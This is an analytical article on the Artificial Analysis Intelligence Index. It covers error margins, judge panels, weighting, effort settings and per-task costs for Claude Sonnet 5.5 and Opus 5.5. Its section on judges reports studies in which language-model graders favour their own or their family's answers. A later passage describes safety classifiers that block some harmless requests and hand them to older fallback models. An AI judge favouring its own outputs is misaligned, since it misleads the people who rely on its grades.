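
Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks. Its authors could have written 66 others of the same kind, and a model would have done somewhat better or worse on those. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance difference. For a model that passes a proportion *p* of *n* tasks, it is

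standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 60% on 66 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 66), or about 6 percentage points. The test has 10% of the weight, so that is 0.6 index points. The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so this test alone makes the index uncertain by about 1.2 points either way.

The calculation treats each task as a single pass or fail, but Artificial Analysis runs each Terminal-Bench task three times. Repeats reduce only the error that comes from the model's own inconsistency, so the standard error for a real model is between 3.5 and 6 percentage points. It would be 3.5 if the model had the same 60% chance of passing every task, because the three attempts would then count as 198 separate trials. It would stay at 6 if the model always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, because repeats would then add no information.

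A model's answers will vary somewhat between runs, because Artificial Analysis normally runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and above zero the same model can answer the same question differently. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of a third of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and is certain to pass or fail each of the others. Its Terminal-Bench score would then vary by about two percentage points from one full run to another, which is 0.2 points on the index. This smaller figure is the relevant one for somebody who cares only about these 66 tasks, but most people read the index as evidence about other work.

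Doing the same calculation for every test gives a rough standard error of 1.1 points for the whole index. This assumes a score of 50% on each of the eight tests that produce percentages and a standard error of 13 Elo points on the other two. Terminal-Bench, CritPt and GDP.pdf, which have 66, 70 and 100 tasks, cause over four fifths of the variance (the square of the standard error). AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam have thousands of questions each and add almost nothing. The estimate is too high where repeats reduce the error. It is probably too low for SciCode, whose subproblems come in linked groups, and for the Elo tests, where it ignores the error from the choice of tasks.

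Comparing two models is more precise than this suggests, because both take the same tests. If the 66 tasks happen to be unusually hard, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes much less. Only tasks where the models get different results affect the difference.

Suppose two models take the same 66 tasks. Both models pass the same 33 and fail the same 20, while the first alone passes nine and the second alone passes four. Their scores are 64% and 56%, a difference of eight percentage points. The standard error of that difference is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 8.5 if each model had taken a separate set of 66 tasks.

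If sharing tasks reduced the error as much on every test, the standard error of a gap in the index would be about one point. A two-point gap would then be roughly at the threshold for statistical significance, and a three-point gap would be clearly above it. On this estimate, Sonnet 5.5's lead over Astra was probably real, but chance and rounding could explain Opus 5.5's lead over Sonnet 5.5. The comparison between Opus and Sonnet may be more precise than this, because two models from the same developer may succeed and fail on much the same tasks.

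Artificial Analysis' methodology gives no error margin for the index as a whole, but it gives 95% intervals for GDPval-AA. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866, plus or minus 26, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1,838, plus or minus 23, both at max effort. The intervals overlap, so the test doesn't clearly separate the two models. The 28-point difference would have amounted to only 0.14 index points.

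These intervals may leave out some of the uncertainty. For Code2Video-AA, a video design test that also uses paired comparisons, Artificial Analysis says the intervals account for the sampling of comparisons but not for variation between tasks or repeated runs. The same is presumably true of GDPval-AA, where a model attempts each task only once.

It is possible to calculate an error margin for a combined score. The research group Epoch AI publishes lower and upper confidence bounds for each model on its own combined measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

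### The judge panels

The calculations so far assume that the judge models, which grade 65% of the index, get it right.

AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, which make up 25% of the index, use panels of three judges from different developers. From version 4.3.1 onwards, the judges for paired comparisons were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Artificial Analysis draws one judge to decide each comparison and balances the draws so that each judge handles a similar share. However, GDPval-AA tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini, which can process those formats directly.

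GDPval-AA presents the two anonymous submissions in random order. Early comparisons pair each model with a wide range of others. Later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because comparing a strong model with a weak one adds little information.

An older panel of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview marks the pass/fail checks in AA-Briefcase. The same judge marks a given check for every model, so a strict judge is equally strict with all of them. Artificial Analysis then turns the results into simulated matches between models to combine them with the ratings from the paired comparisons.

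The other four tests that use a judge model carry 40% of the weight, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades all four. Luna checks each response against an official answer or a written criterion, which leaves less room for subjective judgement than choosing between two presentations. Artificial Analysis says it selected Luna for Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR after comparing the model's decisions with human ones. If Luna did favour OpenAI's models, that would have put the top two models in the September ranking at a disadvantage.

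A new grader can change scores. In August, Luna replaced three older models as the grader for Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience, and another test moved to a newer version. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly because the grading had become more reliable, and that the ranking stayed much the same.

### Do judges favour their own family?

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when they act as judges. This bias is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own answer because that answer really is better.

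*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, which suggests that judges respond to something in the work itself rather than to the model's name. This is a problem for anonymous comparisons like those in GDPval-AA.

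Other studies find that the bias varies widely between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own work, two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. On one set of questions, *UDA* (2025) measured biases from −38% to +90%.

Judges in the office tests also look at images of documents. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that can read images and found that all of them favoured their own output to some degree. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o.

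None of the four September models was on the panel, so the main concern is that judges may favour other models from their own developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates this bias by never letting a judge score its own output. The evidence for family bias is less consistent than the evidence for self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* found a positive bias in nine of twelve pairings among Qwen-based models, but *Play Favorites* found no family bias in the Llama and Mistral models. In the medical study, judges favoured answers from their own family by about as much as they favoured their own. But the family average includes each judge's judgement of its own answer, so it doesn't prove a separate family effect.

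Artificial Analysis uses a mixed panel of judges, which it says reduces bias towards a judge's own model or family. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose Claude Opus 5 picks Anthropic's work 60% of the time when a neutral judge would pick it half the time. As the only judge, it would give Anthropic's models an advantage of about 70 Elo points, worth 0.9 index points across the two Elo tests. On a panel with two neutral judges, the win rate would fall to 53% and the advantage to 23 Elo points, or 0.3 index points.

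If the OpenAI judge were equally biased towards OpenAI's models, the two biases would cancel in a comparison between Sonnet 5.5 and Astra. Models from a developer with no judge on the panel, such as Meta, would still be at a disadvantage against both companies' models. A general bias towards Anthropic's models wouldn't affect the comparison between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Judge bias is therefore unlikely to explain much of the September order, unless it is far stronger than in this example or much stronger in one judge than in another.

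Artificial Analysis has also looked directly for family bias, and found minimal bias in a panel of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 on Harvey LAB-AA, its legal test. That is encouraging, but those judges mark legal documents against fixed criteria rather than choosing the better of two presentations.

A panel can't remove a bias that all its members share. For example, all three judges might overrate neat formatting. According to systems-analysis.ru, more polished formatting accounted for part of Claude Opus 4.1's lead in OpenAI's original GDPval study, where the judges were human experts. The same article reports that those experts agreed with one another only about 71% of the time, so human judges are an imperfect standard too. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time, according to the article.

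### The choice of weights

Even with perfect grading and unlimited tasks, the ranking would depend on weights somebody chose. If a model wins one test by ten percentage points and loses another by ten, moving a tenth of the total weight from the first to the second cuts its lead by two points, as much as the gap between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

Artificial Analysis has changed the weights several times in 2026. Its four categories counted equally in January. In June it raised the agents category to 34% and lowered general to 18%, to put more emphasis on agentic work. By September both were at 30%, and in October it made all four categories equal again. The weight of GDPval-AA fell from 20% in June to 10% in September. Each set of weights is defensible, but so are many others, and models with close scores might change order under some of them.

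Artificial Analysis accepts that its index has limitations and may not apply directly to every use, but is confident that it is more useful for comparing language models than "any other metric in existence today". Its methodology includes no comparison with rival indices to support this claim. A more modest case for the index is that people choosing a model want a summary, and the published weights at least let them see what went into this one and disagree with it.

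Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance, which it describes in *能力指数方法论*, a methodology page in Chinese. Their weights depend on how often each ability comes up in the real work of the field. In the finance and accounting index, business knowledge from AA-Omniscience counts for 30%, and GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase together count for another 30%. For somebody choosing a model for an accounting firm, that index is a better starting point than the Intelligence Index.

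Artificial Analysis' Korean page on AI trends, *AI 트렌드*, includes a second general measure, the Progress Index. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together from the pattern of results. This avoids setting a weight for each test by hand, but someone still has to choose the tests.

Another solution is to show category scores next to the total. Raschka, who treats the index as a broad check on a new model, does this in the gallery. In early November, Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0 there, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A laboratory would learn more from the science score than from the total.

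## Claude Sonnet 5.5: 56 points at the highest effort

With both models at max effort, Sonnet 5.5 scored 18 points higher than Claude Sonnet 5, which it replaced after three months. Artificial Analysis had measured a six-point gain from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, also at max effort, but on an easier set of tests.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Claude Sonnet 5* gives Sonnet 5 a score of 55 under version 4.1.1 of the index, compared with 38 on the September tests. Comparing the 55 with Sonnet 5.5's 56 from 28 September would wrongly suggest that the new model had hardly improved.

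### Where the 18 points came from

Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of command-line work, accounts for a third of the gain. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6%, or roughly 47 of the 66 tasks, and that Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%, or roughly seven. The test makes up a tenth of the index, so the improvement of 60.3 percentage points adds six index points.

The scoring rule probably exaggerates the jump. The test gives no partial credit, so a moderate improvement in reliability can raise the score a lot.

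These are Anthropic's own numbers. Artificial Analysis must have measured a lower score for Sonnet 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, because when it listed the leader on each test in late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was first with 67%, below Anthropic's 70.6%. The gap is at least three percentage points, or about two tasks, which chance or a different harness could explain.

If Terminal-Bench accounted for six points of the increase, the other nine tests accounted for 12. Those nine carry 90% of the weight, so Sonnet 5.5 scored about 13 percentage points higher on them on average. On the two tests that use Elo ratings, that would equal a gain of nearly 270 Elo points.

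For three of the tests there are published results for Sonnet 5.5, which convert into index points like this:

| Test | Result | Measured by | Index points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 1,812 Elo | Artificial Analysis, October | 9.8 | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 70.6% | Anthropic, September | 7.1 | 10 |
| GDPval-AA | 1,838 Elo | Artificial Analysis, November | 6.7 | 10 |

The conversions are approximate because the index uses ratings frozen in September and these Elo figures are from later. Sonnet 5.5 earned about 24 of a possible 35 points on the three tests combined, and about 32 of the other 65. That is roughly two thirds of the available points on long jobs with tools and half of the points elsewhere.

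Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating of any model in October on AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects. Opus 5.5 had a higher total, so Sonnet 5.5 must have scored lower than it on other tests. One of the two paired comparisons in AA-Briefcase is about presentation, so the first place fits Anthropic's description of Sonnet 5.5 as good at polished documents, slides and spreadsheets, with "a sharp eye for design". It fits less well with Anthropic's advice to use Sonnet for well-defined everyday jobs. A model that spends hundreds of turns searching a project's files has an advantage on AA-Briefcase.

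Sonnet 5.5 is also the first Sonnet model to launch with cybersecurity safeguards and fallbacks. Anthropic added them because the model's cybersecurity abilities were comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. Terminal-Bench includes security tasks, so the safeguards could in principle have lowered the model's score on that benchmark.

### How the score depends on effort

Sonnet 5.5 has five effort levels. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, the setting affects everything the model writes, including its reasoning, its replies and the commands it sends to tools. At lower effort the model makes fewer, shorter tool calls. It will still reason about a hard enough problem at low effort, though less than it would at a higher level, because the setting isn't a strict budget.

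| Effort | General description | Anthropic's advice for Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| low | Large token savings, some loss of capability | Chat and other work where delay matters |
| medium | Moderate token savings | Chat, and well-specified jobs with tools |
| high (default) | As many tokens as the task needs | Most work, and harder or longer jobs with tools |
| xhigh | Long jobs, with token budgets in the millions | Only where the customer's own tests show better quality |
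| max | No constraint on token spending | Only where the customer's own tests show better quality |

Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5.5 scored 20 points higher at max effort than at low under version 4.3. Its 56 at max implies a score of about 36 at low, two points below Sonnet 5 at max and 12 below GPT-6 Sol at max. Sonnet 5.5's second place was for its score at max effort, a setting Anthropic doesn't recommend as a starting point.

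The spread grew to 29 points in October, when version 5 of the index replaced several tests. A likely reason is that agentic tests rose from 40% of the weight to 60%. Extra effort is more likely to help in a task of several hundred steps, where the model can check its work and try again, than on a question that tests recall of a fact. Sonnet 5.5 also seems to depend on effort more than some rivals do. The spread for GPT-6.1 Sol, which replaced GPT-6 Sol on 29 September, was 10 points under version 4.3 and 20 under version 5.

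As effort increases, cost rises much faster than the score. Under version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 35 points at low effort, at an average of $0.98 per task, and 58 points at max, at $10.04 per task. Sonnet 5.5's costs probably follow a similar curve. Costs also varied widely for its predecessor, Sonnet 5. Its cheapest setting, with reasoning switched off, cost $0.42 per task under version 4.1.1, while The Decoder reported $2.29 at max under version 4.1.

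Anthropic is blunter about the top setting in its guide for Claude Fable 5.2, a later and larger model. It reserves max for tests of the model's ceiling and for unusual jobs in which neither speed nor token use is a concern, and warns that max often brings only a small gain over xhigh. Artificial Analysis more or less measures that ceiling when it ranks models at max. This is a reasonable basis for a ranking, but few customers will want to pay for max every day.

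### How Artificial Analysis averages the cost

Artificial Analysis introduced cost per task in June 2026 and gave a simple definition: the total cost of running the index, divided by the number of tasks in it. By September Artificial Analysis defined it as a weighted average instead:

cost per task = w₁(C₁/n₁) + w₂(C₂/n₂) + … + w₁₀(C₁₀/n₁₀)

where *C* is the cost of running a test, *n* is the number of tasks in it, and *w* is the test's weight in the index. The cost of each test includes storing text in the cache as well as reading it back. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* also breaks the average down by token type.

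The two definitions give very different results when some tasks are long and others are short. Suppose a model spends $20 on each of the 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase and five cents on each of the 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience. The total is $2,120 for 6,091 tasks, or about 35 cents each. But the two tests have equal weight in the index, so the weighted average of $20 and five cents is just over $10.

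Opus 5.5's actual costs show the same effect. Running the whole index at max effort cost $8,708.20, and the reported cost per task was $5.98. At that rate, the total would cover only 1,456 tasks, but the ten tests contain 9,750 items, so a simple average would be about 89 cents per item. More than 8,000 of those items are short questions from AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, which together have only a quarter of the weight.

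Artificial Analysis may have been weighting its cost-per-task figures all along. In June it reported a cost of $1.78 per task for Claude Opus 4.8. If that was a simple average, and AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam were as large then as in September, the total would have been at least $14,500. That seems too high, because Opus 5.5 later completed a harder set of tests for $8,708 at token prices only 20% lower.

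When Artificial Analysis calculates output tokens per task, it excludes repeated attempts from the task count, but its definition leaves unclear whether it includes their tokens. If it does, the total for a Terminal-Bench task covers three attempts and the total for a GDP.pdf task covers five, so a customer who ran each task once would use fewer tokens than the published average.

The weighted figure is the price of a mixture of work in which 15% of the jobs are like AA-Briefcase, 10% are like Terminal-Bench, and so on. It is the right figure to report alongside the index score because both use the same weights, but it won't predict a user's bill well unless their work has the same mixture.

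### Record token use, and the rest of the bill

According to secondary reports, Sonnet 5.5 at max effort averaged about 193,000 output tokens and $7.60 per task. The post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced confirms that the model's output tokens per task were the highest Artificial Analysis had seen.

An average of 193,000 is striking because Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, the model's reference page, gives a limit of 128,000 output tokens for a single response, reasoning included. Tests in which the model simply answers make up 60% of the index's weight. Even if the model had hit the limit on every one of those answers, it would have needed about 290,000 tokens per task on the agentic tests to bring the average up to 193,000. It surely used far fewer on most questions, so the real figure for agentic tasks was probably higher still. (Counting the tokens from repeated attempts would weaken this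 inference.)

Artificial Analysis measured Sonnet 5 at 70 tokens per second, and Anthropic says Sonnet 5.5 is at least 30% faster. At about 90 tokens per second, Sonnet 5.5 would take about 35 minutes to write 193,000 tokens. In June, on a different set of tests, the slowest model Artificial Analysis mentioned was Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 13.5 minutes.

Sonnet 5 already used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 and took about three times as many turns in agentic tests.

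At $10 per million, 193,000 output tokens cost $1.93, about a quarter of the $7.60 total. The other $5.67 must be for input. A customer typically sends an agent just one set of instructions, but the harness resends the whole history of the job at each step.

If each of *n* steps adds *d* tokens to the history, the model reads back a total of

d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens over the whole job. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so a job with twice as many steps involves about four times as much re-reading.

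Consider a job of 200 steps. In each step, Sonnet 5.5 writes 1,000 tokens and gets 500 back from the computer, all of which stay in the history. Anthropic charges $2.50 per million tokens to store text in the cache for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back. The bill would be:

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 200,000 | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| Storing new text in the cache | 300,000 | $2.50 | $0.75 |
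| Re-reading the history | 29.85 million | $0.20 | $5.97 |
| Total | | | $8.72 |

This invented job has about the same output as Sonnet 5.5's average task and costs a little more, with over two thirds of the cost coming from re-reading. So the reported average of $7.60 is at least plausible. That average mixes short questions, which involve hardly any re-reading, with agentic tasks that must cost well above $7.60 each. If the short questions cost nothing, the agentic tasks would average $19.

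Without the discount for cached text, re-reading the history in the example would cost almost $60, at the normal input price of $2 per million tokens. Storing text for an hour instead of five minutes costs $4 per million tokens, which can be worth paying if the agent has to wait for slow programs. When a stored history of 300,000 tokens expires, storing it again costs 75 cents, while reading it from the cache would have cost 6 cents.

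Cache prices also explain why Sonnet 5.5's low list price saves less than expected on agentic work. Its input and output tokens cost half as much as Opus 5.5's, but Franzen reports that Anthropic cut Opus 5.5's price for cached reads from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens, the same as Sonnet's. With identical token use, the job in the example would cost $11.47 on Opus 5.5, so Sonnet would save 24%, not 50%. A modest increase in the number of steps would cancel that saving.

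### Anthropic's claim of a 30% saving

Anthropic says in its launch announcement that Sonnet 5.5 "costs up to 30% less for most work" than Sonnet 5 and typically needs far fewer tokens for the same work. On the same day, Artificial Analysis reported record token use. Both can be true because they describe different settings.

The two Sonnet models have the same token prices, so any saving has to come from using fewer tokens. Because re-reading grows with the square of the number of steps, an agent that finishes in a sixth fewer steps cuts its re-reading cost by about 30%.

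Artificial Analysis' tests showed no such saving at max effort. Sonnet 5.5 used more output tokens per task than Sonnet 5, at the same price per token. The total cost per task almost certainly rose too, although comparing $7.60 with The Decoder's $2.29 would exaggerate the increase. The $2.29 figure comes from version 4.1, which didn't include AA-Briefcase and its jobs of up to 500 turns. It also assumes the higher list price of $3 and $15.

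The claim is much more plausible for a customer who wants the same quality as before. Sonnet 5.5 at low effort scored within about two points of Sonnet 5 at max, so a setting slightly above low should match the old model's best results, probably at a much lower cost. "The same work" in Anthropic's statement suggests this kind of comparison. Still, "up to" is a weak promise, since a saving of 5% would be consistent with it.

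The effect of switching is harder to predict for customers who change only the model. Both Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 default to high effort, but Anthropic warns that the same level produces a different amount of reasoning on each, and advises developers to test each setting again on their own tasks. The warning also applies to the 18-point gain, which compares the models at "max", where Sonnet 5.5 reasons and works for longer. Part of the gain comes from a better model and part from higher spending, but the two total scores aren't enough to work out how much each contributes.

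Cost depends as much on the kind of work as on the effort setting. Fronset's *When Claude Opus 5.5 Earns Its Price Over Claude Sonnet 5.5* gives costs for three short writing and checking jobs, from a benchmark meant to find the cheapest adequate model for each kind of task. Sonnet 5.5 cost one cent to write prompts for an image generator, three cents to judge whether a claim stayed consistent, and five cents to write prompts for sections of a document. Opus 5.5 cost between two and twelve times as much for the same jobs. On the index, with its long agentic tasks and max effort, Sonnet 5.5 cost more than Opus 5.5.

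## Claude Opus 5.5: 58 points and a two-point lead over Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, six days before Sonnet 5.5. It scored 58, seven points above its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists at 51 under the same version of the index. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic claims only that the model performs at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, but it scored higher on the index than Fable 5.1, which had 53.

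Anthropic cut its prices at the same time, most steeply for cached text:

| Price per million tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $5.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Output | $25.00 | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| Storing text in the cache (5 minutes) | $6.25 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Reading text from the cache | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

Anthropic estimates that typical workloads cost 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, partly because the new model uses fewer tokens. On long agentic jobs, the price cuts alone could save more than that. The hypothetical 200-step job in the section on Sonnet 5.5 would cost $21.80 at Opus 5's prices and $11.47 at Opus 5.5's, a saving of 47% even if token use stays the same. Most of the saving comes from cheaper cache reads.

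Artificial Analysis reports that running the whole index on Opus 5.5 at max effort took 260 million output tokens, about three times the median of 88 million for comparable models. It puts the cost at $8,708.20. Output, at $20 per million tokens, accounts for $5,200 of that, or 60%, and input accounts for the rest. Output probably makes up a smaller share of the $5.98 average cost per task, because that average gives more weight to long agentic jobs than the total does.

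### Where the two points came from

The two Claude models can be compared on three of the ten tests. The last column shows each difference multiplied by the test's weight, with a plus sign where Opus gains.

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Effect on Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (October) | 15% | Below 1,812 Elo | 1,812 Elo | Negative, size unknown |
| GDPval-AA (November) | 10% | 1,866 Elo | 1,838 Elo | +0.14 |
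| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Anthropic's runs) | 10% | 66.4% | 70.6% | −0.42 |
| The other seven tests | 65% | – | – | At least +2.28 |

The last row shows the remainder if the lead was exactly two points. In that case, Opus 5.5 had to gain 2.28 points on Sonnet across the other seven tests, plus whatever it lost on AA-Briefcase. Those seven tests carry 65% of the weight, so its lead on them would have averaged at least 3.5 percentage points. Because the published scores are rounded, this minimum could be between two and five percentage points.

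Sonnet 5.5 had October's highest rating on AA-Briefcase, and every 40 Elo points of its lead over Opus would mean another 0.3 index points for Opus to make up on other evaluations. The two models nearly tied on GDPval-AA, where Anthropic put Sonnet two points behind Opus at launch. That difference was worth at most 0.2 index points, whether the two points are Elo points or points on the index's converted scale.

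Opus 5.5 seems to have won the index mainly on tests where the model simply answers, which make up 60 of the 65 percentage points in the last row. Sonnet was slightly ahead overall on the three long agentic tests in the table. This is odd, because Anthropic sells Opus, the more expensive model, for long-running agents. However, the result depends partly on Anthropic's own Terminal-Bench figures, and the Elo ratings are more recent than the frozen ones in the September score.

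Part of Opus's lead probably comes from AA-Omniscience. Larger models generally remember more facts, and Opus's price suggests that it is larger than Sonnet, although Anthropic doesn't publish model sizes. A ten-percentage-point lead in accuracy on that test would add one index point, half of the published gap.

In *Claude Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5*, an engineer's comparison, Aleinikov (2026) found Sonnet within about two points of Opus on most of the benchmarks Anthropic published at launch. A two-point deficit on each of the seven remaining tests would lower Sonnet's index score by 1.3 points. Sonnet's small net gain on Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA would then reduce Opus's lead to about one point, the smallest lead that rounding allows.

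### Terminal-Bench: Anthropic's runs and outside runs

Sonnet's win on Terminal-Bench 4.0 drew attention at launch. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the cheaper model had beaten Anthropic's flagship. The margin was 4.2 percentage points, or just under three of the 66 tasks.

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Opus 5.5*, gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for the Opus score, which is what 330 independent attempts, five at each task, would produce. If Sonnet's score has a similar error, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, so the two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

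Outside runs gave both models lower scores than Anthropic reported. In late November the top three on Artificial Analysis' page for the test were Kimi K3.1 Pro (also the leader in October) at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Neither Claude 5.5 model was in the top three, so neither can have scored above 64.1%. Sonnet was therefore at least 6.5 percentage points (more than four tasks) below Anthropic's figure, and Opus at least 2.3 points below. The two models may also have ranked in a different order than in Anthropic's results.

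The harness is one likely cause. Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, is more elaborate than the bare mini-swe-agent that Artificial Analysis uses. Such a harness can give the model special tools for searching and editing files, or condense an overlong history. Either can prevent mistakes, which matter a lot on a test with no partial credit.

Anthropic checked its setup against the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which lists Claude Opus 5 at 51.8% in Claude Code. Anthropic's setup gave 52.3%. This is decent evidence that Anthropic wasn't inflating its scores, but it doesn't show how its models perform in a simpler harness.

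Limits on steps, time and response length can also lower a score. A model that keeps checking its work may reach Artificial Analysis' 500-step limit or the benchmark's own time limit before finishing the task. It can also reach the limit on a single response, which is 128,000 tokens for both Opus and Sonnet.

In a blog post also titled *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes reaching that last limit when asking Sonnet 5.5 for a simple SVG drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. At max effort, the model reasoned for 128,000 tokens, at a cost of $1.28, and ran out before producing a drawing. Opus 5.5 had failed in the same way the week before. At xhigh effort, Sonnet 5.5 finished in 41 seconds for 5.74 cents.

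More effort is therefore not always better. Artificial Analysis ran Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench at max for the index, while Anthropic reported the xhigh result because it was the model's highest. Aleinikov noticed that Sonnet 5.5 also scored lower at max than at xhigh on FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code. Reporting the best of several settings also tends to overstate a model's ability slightly, because the best result is more likely to include some luck.

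Artificial Analysis has since added Terminal-Bench 4.1, which scores the same 66 tasks with updated checks. Presumably some of the old checks passed bad work or failed good work, but those errors would have affected Anthropic's runs too.

Artificial Analysis' uniform runs are better for comparing models from different companies, but Anthropic's runs may be more useful to somebody who plans to use Opus or Sonnet inside Claude Code. If the two models had tied in Artificial Analysis' runs, Opus would have needed an average lead of at least 2.9 percentage points on the other seven tests, rather than 3.5.

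### What "max with fallback" means

The full label on the index result is "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback". Adaptive reasoning means the model decides how much to reason about each problem. When the safeguards stop a request, the fallback passes it to an older Claude model.

In Anthropic's benchmark runs, Claude Opus 4.8 took over cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Opus 5 took over tasks in biology and frontier language model development. The word "default" suggests that Artificial Analysis used the same arrangement. It had already tested another model this way. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback" at the top of an earlier version of the index.

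Artificial Analysis publishes one score for Opus 5.5 and the older models that sometimes answer in its place, so the 58 reflects the substitutes' correct answers and mistakes too. This is the relevant figure for customers because it measures the service they would be buying. It is less suitable for judging what Opus 5.5 could do by itself, and Anthropic thinks the interventions probably lowered the model's benchmark results.

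The safeguards probably have a small effect on Opus 5.5's score, much smaller than they would without a fallback. Suppose they stopped 5% of the work by weight, those tasks were of average difficulty, and Opus 5 answered all of them. Opus 5 scores seven points lower on the index, so Opus 5.5 would lose about 0.35 points. If each stopped task scored zero instead, Opus 5.5 would lose 2.9 points and fall behind Sonnet 5.5.

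Zapier counted stopped tasks as failures when it ran its original AutomationBench on Opus 5.5 without a fallback. Anthropic says the resulting score was lower than the model would achieve in practice.

An ordinary test question can trigger the safeguards because classifiers, the programs that screen requests, sometimes flag harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its safeguards, while it works on reducing false alarms. Besides Terminal-Bench's security tasks, the natural science questions in Humanity's Last Exam could plausibly trigger a classifier.

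Artificial Analysis' launch post about Sonnet 5.5 doesn't mention a fallback for either model, and lists Opus 5.5 only as "Opus 5.5 (max)", so the omission is little evidence that Sonnet 5.5 ran without one. Sonnet 5.5 also came with cybersecurity fallbacks, and Artificial Analysis most likely ran both models with Anthropic's defaults.

Both models have safeguards for cybersecurity and against distillation, which is training a rival model on another model's output. Sonnet 5.5 kept Sonnet 5's biology safeguards, while Opus 5.5 has the expanded ones that Anthropic built for the Fable models. If the safeguards affected the comparison at all, they probably lowered Opus's score more than Sonnet's, and the same may be true of the Terminal-Bench results.

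### Why the model with the higher token price cost less

Opus 5.5 cost an average of $5.98 per index task, about 21% less than Sonnet 5.5's reported $7.60, although its input and output tokens cost twice as much.

Cached text costs the same on both models, which explains part of this and matters more on longer jobs. If the hypothetical job from the Sonnet 5.5 section took the same number of steps on both models, Opus would cost 83% more than Sonnet for 20 steps, 32% more for 200 and 16% more for 500.

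This narrows the difference but can't reverse it. For Opus to come out cheaper, it must have used fewer tokens, and Sonnet's record output suggests that it did. A moderate reduction in the number of steps would be enough:

| Cost | Sonnet 5.5, 200 steps | Opus 5.5, 200 steps | Opus 5.5, 140 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $2.00 | $4.00 | $2.80 |
| Storing new text | $0.75 | $1.50 | $1.05 |
| Re-reading the history | $5.97 | $5.97 | $2.92 |
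| Total | $8.72 | $11.47 | $6.77 |

With 30% fewer steps, Opus costs 22% less than Sonnet, close to the difference on the index. Its output still costs more than Sonnet's, but cutting the steps by 30% halves the cost of re-reading. Opus breaks even with Sonnet at about 167 steps. The real runs surely differed in other ways, such as how much the models wrote at each step, but a dramatic difference in efficiency isn't necessary to explain the result.

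The calculation assumes that the cache always works. Artificial Analysis bases its cost figures on live measurements of each model's cache hit rate, not on the rate during the test. When text isn't in the cache, the customer pays the normal input price, which is 20 times the cached price for Opus and ten times for Sonnet. If one token in 20 missed the cache, the 140-step Opus job and the 200-step Sonnet job would each cost about $2.70 to $2.80 more. Cache misses therefore raise the cost per task but are less likely to change which model costs less.

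Aleinikov reads Anthropic's cost charts as showing that Sonnet 5.5 saves money at low and medium effort, but at higher effort gives similar results to Opus 5.5 at a similar cost per task. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Sonnet 5.5 to high, so customers who switch from Opus to Sonnet without choosing an effort level also move to a higher one and may not save money.

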